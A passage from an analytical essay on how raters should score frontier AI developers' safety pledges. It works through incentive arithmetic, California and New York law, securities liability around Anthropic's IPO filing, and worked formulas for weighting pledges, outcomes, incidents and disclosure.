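| 5 | 15 | Companies with *p* above 2/3 | 83% |
| 5 | 7.5 | Companies with *p* above 1/3 | 67% |
| 5 | 0 | All of them | 50% |
| 0 | 15 | None | No pledges |

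If raters give credit for pledges and don't penalize broken ones, every company pledges, so a pledge doesn't distinguish one company from another. The studies of climate targets suggest that raters have come close to this rule in practice. A rater who penalizes broken pledges but gives no credit before results gives companies a reason not to pledge, since a pledge can only lose them points. They may still make pledges to please customers or staff.

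Pledges are most informative when the rater gives some credit for making one and a larger penalty for missing it. But companies must expect the penalty to be applied. If outsiders notice only half of all missed pledges, the expected penalty for a miss falls from 15 to 7.5, as in the second row. If they notice only a third, it falls to 5, and any company with even a small chance of delivering will pledge.

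Delay has the same effect. Because the credit comes before the penalty, a company that is about to raise money may care much more about the credit. A company could also escape the penalty by withdrawing the pledge before it falls due, as four developers did in effect with their promises to pause. If it loses only the original 5 points, it has benefited from a better rating in the meantime without any penalty. Raters should deduct more for withdrawing a pledge than they awarded for making it, unless the company has a good reason unrelated to convenience.

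The calculation ignores that companies don't know their exact chances of delivering, so an overconfident company will pledge when it shouldn't. It also ignores that companies can improve their chances by working harder. They have a reason to do so only if the penalty for failing matters more to them than the cost of delivering, as with sustainability-linked bonds.

### Scoring silence

A common complaint about penalties for missed pledges is that they favour companies that never promised anything. The complaint is correct but incomplete. With a credit of 5 for pledging and a penalty of 15 for missing the target, a company that pledges and misses ends up at −10, while a company that makes no pledge stays at 0.

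A rater can also deduct points from a company that makes no pledge. If the deduction is *s* points, a company will pledge when *a* + *s* > (1 − *p*)*m*. A deduction of 4 would lower the threshold for *p* from 2/3 to 2/5. This affects the company's decision in the same way as raising the credit from 5 to 9, so it also attracts less reliable pledges.

The rater would have to deduct 10 points for silence to keep a company that breaks its pledge from ever scoring below a silent one. But then *a* + *s* equals *m*, and every company with any chance of delivering will pledge. The same happens with any other numbers. A rater that fully protects companies that break their pledges can't learn anything from which companies make them.

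Scoring what developers do alongside what they promise works better. Suppose that monitoring agents earns up to 20 points and breaking a pledge loses 10. One developer promises to monitor all its agents but monitors only 80%, so it gets 16 points for monitoring and loses 10 for the broken pledge, which leaves 6. Another promises nothing and monitors 20%, which earns it 4, so the developer that tried and fell short scores higher, as it should.

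If the silent developer also monitored 80% of its agents, it would score 16, and the whole 10-point gap would come from the broken promise. That penalty may be right in a rating meant to hold companies accountable, but it looks excessive in one meant to predict harm, since both developers would be monitoring the same share of their agents. A rater trying to predict harm could instead respond to the miss mainly by giving less credit to that company's next pledges.

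It still makes sense to deduct points for silence on a few pledges that any frontier developer ought to make, such as a commitment on what it will do if a model reaches a danger threshold, because a rater can learn something about a company from its refusal to answer that question.

### What the law adds

California can also penalize a developer for breaking a pledge, but its maximum fine of $1 million per violation is small for a large company. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reported that Anthropic had revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, or $1 million about every 12 minutes. Gallagher doubts that the fine will deter such companies, but a public finding that a company had broken its own safety rules might hurt it more.

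California's law, Senate Bill 53, also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, or about whether a large developer follows its framework. It exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. The ban gives some legal backing to reports of current practice as well as to pledges. But a developer can legally drop a pledge by changing its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Raters can then judge the justification. Stelling and colleagues complain that without one, outsiders can't easily tell a sensible update from a weaker commitment.

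New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also requires developers to publish frameworks and follow them, with fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. The largest possible fines are in Europe. Companies can sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice and use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, which allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue. For Anthropic, 3% of its revenue for those nine months alone would be about $1 billion, a thousand times California's maximum for one violation. The European Commission has been able to impose these fines only since August 2026, so it is too early to know how readily it will do so.

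A developer's most detailed pledges may not be legally binding. Shortly before California's law took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. Gallagher describes this document as much thinner than the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, with levels of risk but no binding safeguards attached to them. Stelling and colleagues rated the Responsible Scaling Policy, which stayed voluntary, because it was more comprehensive, so Anthropic's top score from SaferAI is for the document with less legal force. A rater should check which document contains a pledge before deciding how much partial credit to give it.

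### What audits add

An outside audit makes it more likely that somebody will notice a broken pledge, which raises the expected penalty even if the penalty itself stays the same. Anthropic writes and publishes its own account of how it is meeting its voluntary commitments, last updated in July 2026. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also provides for outside review of its risk reports. Pledges covered by such a review deserve more credit, as long as the reviewers are independent and can publish what they find.

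Gallagher warns that audits are only as good as the standards they check against. An auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed its compliance framework, because, in her view, the company designed it to be easy to pass. Financial auditing avoids this problem because companies don't write their own accounting rules. In the United States, an expert non-profit writes them under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission.

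Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, sees some merit in California's looser approach because the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards. Gallagher largely agrees about policymakers but does not accept that the companies should write the standards instead. For a rater, who writes a standard matters less than whether the audited company could have made it easy to meet.

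### Promises to investors

Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026, after the company and some existing shareholders sold 980 million of them at $83 each. The sale exposed Anthropic to a potentially much larger penalty for misleading statements than any fine under California's AI law. Under Section 11 of the US Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue if the registration statement, the document a company files before selling shares, contains a materially false statement or leaves out a fact needed to keep it from being misleading. They don't have to prove the company meant to deceive anyone.

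Damages depend on how far the shares fall below the $83 offering price. If a false statement about safety caused Anthropic's shares to drop to $63, the loss on all 980 million would be $19.6 billion. Investors would have no such claim while the price stayed above the offering price. The shares opened at $111.50, so they would have to fall by more than a quarter from there before investors had a claim.

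US law usually shields companies' forecasts from lawsuits if they come with proper warnings. This shield doesn't cover initial public offerings, although courts still take the warnings into account. A broken pledge isn't necessarily a false statement, because the company may have sincerely planned to keep it and later changed its mind. But in a 2015 case involving the pharmacy company Omnicare, the Supreme Court held that even a sincere opinion can mislead investors if the company leaves out important facts about its basis. An investor would therefore have a much better case if Anthropic had already decided to drop a pledge, or knew that it couldn't keep it, when it filed. This kind of liability makes a pledge a better signal because it costs insincere companies more than unlucky ones.

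Companies can protect themselves by promising less. Anthropic's IPO filing has 93 pages of risk factors. Anthropic warned that it couldn't guarantee that its safeguards would be adequate or that it would correctly identify capabilities it should restrict, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reported that Anthropic also warned that its models could develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place. An investor who read these warnings would struggle to argue that Anthropic had promised safety. Anthropic also admitted little by listing these risks, since companies going public commonly list a great many, as Jay Ritter, an expert on such offerings, noted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

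A rater can check Anthropic's other promises against its S-1 filing, because false statements in the filing are so expensive. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the filing that Anthropic still planned to slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort. On the day of the listing, Dario Amodei appeared to promise more. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, he said that Anthropic would pace its training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe", and wouldn't bend to business or political pressure.

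Amodei's statement should add very little to a rating. It sets no threshold and lets Anthropic decide when it is confident enough. It also wasn't part of the registration statement, so investors would have to sue under the general rule against securities fraud, which requires proof that the company acted knowingly or recklessly. Courts often dismiss broad assurances like this one as too vague for investors to rely on.

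Who controls Anthropic affects how likely it is to keep an expensive pledge. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, and a trust with no financial stake generally elects a majority of the board. The company also has a legal duty to balance profit against the interests of people its conduct affects. Ordinary shareholders will therefore find it hard to force Anthropic to abandon a pledge, which weakens Hermle and Leicht's argument in this case, but they will find it just as hard to enforce one.

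Securities law also protects only investors. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, argues that AI needs a second prospectus covering the risks to everyone else. If a company quietly breaks a safety pledge and saves money, its shares may rise, and its investors will have nothing to sue over. Moran mentions a lawsuit by advocacy groups against Anthropic and other developers, but it accuses them of knowingly building models that could cause catastrophic harm, not of breaking a pledge.

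In a November 2 amendment to its filing, Anthropic disclosed that it "may imminently meet" its own policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. Rijo (2026) explains in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that meeting that definition could trigger extra safety rules. Companies rarely warn that a conditional pledge is about to take effect. A rater could write down now what the policy requires at that point, and give Anthropic credit if it complies.

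## How to set the weights, with a worked example

A rater who gives partial credit for a pledge has to decide how much credit to give and how heavily to weigh it relative to the company's record. The rating below is an illustration, not a published standard, and its two developers, A and B, are invented.

### From a pledge to a forward score

The rater scores each developer from 0 to 100 on three things. C is the score for its present practice. T is the score its practice would get if it kept its pledge. O is the outcome score, which is based on incidents and safety tests.

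The rater has to score C and T on the same criteria, or the difference between them is meaningless. The 65 weighted criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* would be a reasonable starting point, as long as the rater scores C on what the company does and T on what it has promised. A pledge with no date or measure gets no credit, because the rater can't use it to score T.

The forward score, F, combines present practice with a discounted pledge:

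*F = C + p(T − C)*

Developer A scores 50 for its practice and has promised improvements that would raise its score to 90. If the delivery probability, p, is one in three, the rater counts a third of the promised 40-point gain, and A's forward score is 63.3.

MSCI projects companies' emissions with a formula of the same form, but its baseline assumes that a company without targets will get worse. The formula for F assumes that a developer's practice will stay as good as it is now. That may be too generous, because monitoring that is adequate for today's model may not be for the next one. A rater who expects a developer's practice to become less adequate should replace C with a lower figure.

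The overall rating, R, is a weighted average of the forward score and the outcome score:

*R = wF + (1 − w)O*

The weight w is the share of the rating that depends on the forward score. MSCI uses w for a different quantity, the credibility weight, and p plays that role here.

### Estimating the delivery probability

The obvious estimate of p, the share of past pledges that the company kept, can be far too confident. It would give 100% to a company that has made one pledge and kept it.

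A common remedy in statistics is to start with a prior, which is a belief about p from before the rater looks at the record. The example uses a prior called Beta(2,2). It says that p is most likely to be near a half and unlikely to be close to 0 or 1. In practice, the rater just acts as if the company had already kept two pledges and broken two:

*p = (pledges kept + 2) / (pledges due + 4)*

| Record | Share kept | p |
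|---|---|---|
| No pledges due yet | none | 50% |
| 1 of 1 | 100% | 60% |
| 1 of 5 (developer A) | 20% | 33% |
| 4 of 5 (developer B) | 80% | 67% |
| 40 of 50 | 80% | 78% |

The prior matters less as the record grows. With only five pledges each, A's true rate of keeping pledges could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 65%, and B's from 35% to 91%. Even so, there is about a 93% chance that B is more reliable than A, if past pledges are a fair guide to the new ones.

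Beta(2,2) is a judgement that no study of AI developers directly supports. The 53% average that Wang and colleagues found for the White House commitments is close to the prior's mean of one half, but it measures what companies disclosed rather than what they delivered. They also found that members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, consistently scored higher than other signatories. It seems better to rely on each company's own record than to give members a more favourable prior, which would let companies improve their ratings by joining.

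A company could also inflate p by making easy promises. If A made ten trivial pledges and kept them all, its record would be 11 of 15, its p would rise to 68%, and its forward score would go from 63.3 to 77.4. The rater can prevent this by counting only past pledges of similar cost and difficulty. This shortens the record, which leaves p closer to a half. The rater also has to fix the categories before looking at the outcomes, because otherwise a company can argue that none of its failures is comparable.

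The other obvious way to game the score is to exaggerate a promise. If A promised to reach 100 rather than 90 and p stayed at a third, its forward score would rise by another 3.3 points. The rater should therefore lower p as promises get bigger. Here, the larger promise adds less to the score than the smaller one if the rater puts its chance of delivery below about 27%.

### How the weights change the ranking

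Developer A has ambitious targets but a poor record, with an outcome score of 40. Developer B scores 55 for its present practice, which it has promised to raise to 60, and its outcome score is 60. Their ranking depends on the weight w and on how the rater treats their pledges.

| Credit for pledges | A's forward score | B's forward score | A ranks higher if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 90 | 60 | w is above 0.4 |
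| Discounted by p | 63.3 | 58.3 | w is above 0.8 |
| None | 50 | 55 | never |

With full credit, A's rating is 90w + 40(1 − w), or 40 + 50w. B's rating is 60 at any weight, so the two are equal when w is 0.4. The second row works the same way. In the last row, A has the lower score on both measures, so no weight can put it ahead.

If w is 0.5, A leads 65 to 60 with full credit for pledges, but B leads 59.2 to 51.7 with the discount. With the discount, B stays ahead for any w below 0.8. In this example, at least, the treatment of pledges matters more than the exact weight. For A to lead at w = 0.5, its delivery probability would have to be above 71%, and given A's record, the chance of that is about 1%.

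The prior has some influence too. If the rater used the raw shares of 20% and 80%, A would never overtake B.

### Choosing w

Calculation alone cannot settle w. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, calls weights "essentially value judgements" whichever method produces them. Equal weights are also a judgement, and they can hide the fact that no evidence supports them.

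One method in the handbook is to give each expert a fixed number of points to divide among the indicators. It works for up to 10 or 12 indicators, but with more than that, experts struggle to be consistent. The AI Safety Index has 37, so its reviewers could sensibly divide points among its six domains but not among all its indicators. Dividing points between a forward score and an outcome score would be easier still.

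The rater should then publish the ranking under several different weights. The handbook did this for an index of countries' technological achievement. Finland came first under all five weighting methods, while South Korea ranked anywhere from second to sixth. A reader can trust Finland's position much more than South Korea's.

An indicator's stated weight can also differ from its real influence on the rating. Suppose w is 0.5, but developers' forward scores range only from 55 to 65 while their outcome scores range from 20 to 80. Differences in forward scores can then move the rating by at most 5 points, and differences in outcome scores by up to 30, so outcomes would largely decide the ranking. *Ratings and rankings* (2011) shows that this problem is common in composite ratings. In most of the cases it examined, correlations between the indicators meant that no choice of weights could give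 each one its intended importance. A rater therefore has to check afterwards which scores most affected the ratings.

For a rating meant to predict harm, data on later harm can eventually help choose w. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates trucks and buses in the United States, uses inspections, crashes and past violations to decide which companies to investigate. FMCSA's *Safety Measurement System (SMS) Methodology* (2026) cites a 2014 test in which companies that the system had flagged in at least one category had a 79% higher future crash rate than active companies with no flags. The agency was testing its own system, but AI raters have no comparable test.

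Raters could start by saving each year's component scores and checking which w would have best predicted the next year's incidents, relative to exposure. With nine developers and such uncertain incident rates, a useful answer would take years.

### When a good score hides a bad one

R is a compensatory average, like the AI Safety Index's average of domains, so a high forward score can make up for a poor record. The OECD handbook illustrates the problem with two countries. One scores 21, 1, 1 and 1 on four indicators, and the other scores 6 on all four. Both average 6, although their conditions would be very different.

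A geometric mean, which multiplies the scores and takes a root, penalizes such imbalances. It gives the first country 2.14 and the second 6. For the two developers at w = 0.5, with full credit for pledges, the calculation is:

*A: √(90 × 40) = 60*

*B: √(60 × 60) = 60*

A's five-point lead becomes a tie. Both kinds of mean belong to a larger family, which *A Comparative Review of Methods to Create a Composite Index* (2026) writes as a single formula with an adjustable parameter. With two equally weighted scores, x and y, and r for the parameter, it becomes:

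*M = ((xʳ + yʳ) / 2)^(1/r)*

The lower the parameter, the more a weak score counts.

| Parameter r | Type of mean | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Arithmetic | 65 | 60 |
| Approaching 0 | Geometric | 60 | 60 |
| −1 | Harmonic | 55.4 | 60 |
| Approaching −∞ | Lowest score only | 40 | 60 |

The type of mean also affects which score a company has more reason to improve. With the arithmetic mean, Company A gains 5 points by raising either score by 10. With the geometric mean, it gains 7.1 points by raising its outcome score from 40 to 50, but only 3.2 by raising its forward score from 90 to 100.

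A geometric mean can be too harsh, since a single zero brings the whole rating to zero. *The Token Efficiency Index* (2026), a composite measure of how efficiently organizations use AI tokens, replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. This keeps the calculation possible, but an organization with a zero still ranks near the bottom. The index also compares the arithmetic and geometric means, because a large gap between them shows that an organization's strong scores are offsetting a weak one. A safety rater could publish both means for the same reason.

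The discount is still needed with the geometric mean. The geometric mean alone brings A down to a tie with B, but it uses A's full forward score of 90, which depends on a promise A will probably break. With the discount as well, A gets 50.3 and B gets 59.2.

Adding up scores also assumes that weaknesses don't make each other worse. In the OECD handbook's example, several air pollutants together harm plants more than the sum of their separate effects. Poor isolation of AI agents and slow responses to alerts probably interact the same way, because each is most dangerous when the other is also present. A rater could combine the two into one indicator and give it the lower of their scores.

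### Caps

A cap is blunter than a geometric mean and easier to explain. *Calendar Year 2026 Hospital Outpatient Prospective Payment System* (2025) introduced one for American hospitals. CMS, the agency that runs the public health insurance programme Medicare, gives hospitals one to five stars based on five groups of measures. It was concerned that some hospitals had earned five stars despite poor safety. In 2026, a hospital whose safety score is in the lowest quarter can't get more than four stars. From 2027, CMS will instead take one star from every hospital in that group, except those that have only one.

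CMS estimated from 2024 data that the cap would lower the ratings of 14 of 2,847 hospitals and the deduction would lower the ratings of 459, according to Mondaq's *CMS updates pay price rules and adds new quality steps for 2026*. A cap changes little if few companies combine a high overall score with a very bad result. None of the AI developers currently does, so raters could adopt a cap now without appearing to target anyone.

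For AI developers, the cap could limit a rating to 15 points above the outcome score. If A received full credit for its pledge, the cap would lower its rating from 65 to 55, below B's. With the discount, A's rating is 51.7, so the cap wouldn't change it. Because this cap moves with the outcome score, a company can't escape it by edging just past a threshold.

Two features of the hospital rule would work badly for AI. The rule applies only to hospitals with at least three safety measures, so that no hospital loses a star on too little evidence. But AI developers decide how much to disclose and could avoid the cap by publishing less, so those that withhold results should be capped by default. The rule also compares hospitals with one another, which could hide a decline across a whole industry, as with MSCI's ESG ratings. AI raters should use a fixed standard instead.

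### Separate scores

The simplest protection against a misleading average is to publish what went into it. MSCI lets its users see a company's projected emissions with its targets taken at face value and with no targets at all, alongside the discounted projection. The same can be done for the two developers at w = 0.5:

| | No credit | Discounted | Full credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45 | 51.7 | 65 |
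| B | 57.5 | 59.2 | 60 |

These figures show that up to 20 points of A's rating depend on a promise, compared with 2.5 of B's. Someone who distrusts the estimate of p can ignore the middle column. The rater should print the outcome score next to the figures, because a buyer and a legislator may want to weigh it differently.

Companies will quote whichever number makes them look best. The rater can limit this by naming one number as the official rating and allowing companies to advertise only that one.

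### When a pledge falls due

The rater should rescore a company when one of its targets comes due, even if the next edition of the rating is months away. On the day the company announces a target, the rater should write down what evidence would count as meeting it, so that the company can't reinterpret its promise later.

If A delivers, its practice score becomes 90 and its rating 65. If it misses and its practice hasn't changed, the rater removes the credit and A's rating returns to 45. The discounted rating of 51.7 is the average of these two ratings, weighted by their probabilities. Each miss also lowers p for the next pledge, in A's case from 33% to 30%.

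This is fair as a forecast, but it penalizes failure too little. A has had an extra 6.7 points since the announcement and merely returns to its original score. It can then get 6 points by making another promise of the same size. To prevent this, the rater could remove the credit after a miss and deduct a further 13.3 points, twice what the credit was worth. That would leave A at 31.7, and the extra deduction would last as long as A had held the credit. On points alone, pledging would then benefit only companies with a better than even chance of delivering. The extra deduction should appear on a separate line, because readers who only want a forecast of harm should leave it out.

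Companies could respond by setting distant due dates to keep the credit for years. If the rating covers the next twelve months, the rater should count a pledge only for the part of the year when it would be in force. A pledge due in three years would then get no credit yet. A pledge due in six months would get half the credit, and A's rating would be 48.3.

A lapsed target should count as missed unless the company shows that it met the target. Suppose B, which kept four of the five pledges that came due, had also let three others lapse. Its record would be four of eight, and its p would fall from 67% to 50%. The success rate for corporate emissions targets varied by a similar amount depending on how lapsed targets were counted.

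The rater can treat a weakened pledge as partly lapsed. If A lowered its promise from 90 to 70, it would be withdrawing half of the 40-point improvement, so the rater would record half a missed pledge and score the rest as a new one. If a company has a good reason to withdraw a pledge, such as a new law that forbids what it promised, the rater can drop the pledge from the record. The rater has to decide whether the reason is good enough, since almost every company will claim to have a good one. Replacing a target with a stricter one shouldn't count as a miss if the new due date is no later than the old one.

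### How incidents fade and what repairs earn

Suppose A starts with 100 points and loses 20 for weak test results and 40 for a serious breach, leaving an outcome score of 40. In a rating meant to predict harm, the deduction for the breach should start to shrink only after someone outside the company has verified the repair with tests on newer models. Otherwise, A could regain the points just by waiting.

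A verified repair might reduce the deduction from 40 to 30 straight away, after which it would halve every year.

| Time | Deduction for the breach | A's outcome score |
|---|---|---|
| Before a verified repair | 40 | 40 |
| On verification | 30 | 50 |
| One year later | 15 | 65 |
| Two years later | 7.5 | 72.5 |

These numbers are judgements as well. Truck safety offers a rough precedent. A serious violation that FMCSA finds in an investigation leads to a 12-month alert, and the Federal Register (2024) lists a greater focus on recent violations among the changes to the system. In a rating meant to hold companies accountable, the deduction could stay at 40 for a fixed period, such as three years, regardless of what the company repairs.

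If another incident has the same cause, the rater should restore the full deduction, because the recurrence would suggest that the developer had fixed one flaw but not the underlying weakness. The rater should also never return more points for a repair than it deducted for the incident, or a company could raise its rating by causing problems and fixing them.

Several incidents with the same cause need only one deduction, but its size should reflect the number of victims. FMCSA decided to combine more than 2,000 violation codes into about 100 groups because it found that whether a safety problem exists matters more than how many ways an inspector has documented it. It also lists crashes that a trucking company could not have prevented but leaves them out of the company's crash score. AI raters could likewise list, but not score, incidents that a customer caused by ignoring clear instructions.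 Developers would be tempted to blame customers for everything, so the rater should decide which incidents to exclude, as FMCSA does for crashes.

### Rewarding disclosure without excusing the incident

A developer that finds an incident can report it or hope that nobody notices. Suppose the incident would normally cost 20 points, and the rater reduces this to 15 if the company reports it promptly. If it hides the incident and outsiders find out, it loses *h* points. If the chance of discovery is *q*, a company that cares only about its rating will report the incident when

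*15 < q × h*

| Chance that outsiders find out | Penalty needed for concealment |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | More than 30 |
| 1 in 4 | More than 60 |
| 1 in 10 | More than 150 |

The last penalty is larger than the whole scale. When outsiders rarely discover incidents, no set of weights can make honesty the better strategy for a company, so the rater needs auditors with access to the company's logs.

The reduction has a precedent outside safety. Under CMS's rules on publishing prices, a hospital can in some circumstances have its fine cut by 35% if it accepts the finding against it and gives up its right to a hearing. The government already knows about the violation by then, and the aim is to settle cases faster. An AI rater wants to learn about incidents it would otherwise miss, so it should reserve the full reduction for reports of those incidents. OpenAI would have received little reduction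 for reporting its part in the Hugging Face breach, because the victim had already announced the intrusion.

The reduction should always be a share of the deduction and never a bonus, because companies could collect bonus points by reporting trivial incidents. The reporting deadline should run from the first internal alert. Otherwise, a company could delay reporting by saying its investigation is unfinished.

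A developer could still avoid both penalties by not looking for incidents. Suppose a developer loses 25 points when outsiders discover an incident it didn't know about. With a one in four chance of discovery, it loses an average of 6.25 points per missed incident, against 15 for finding and reporting the incident. To remove this advantage, the rater has to deduct points for poor monitoring. If w is 0.5 and the rater expects one such incident a year, a developer that doesn't monitor its agents should lose at least 9 points from its practice score, whether or not anyone has found an incident.
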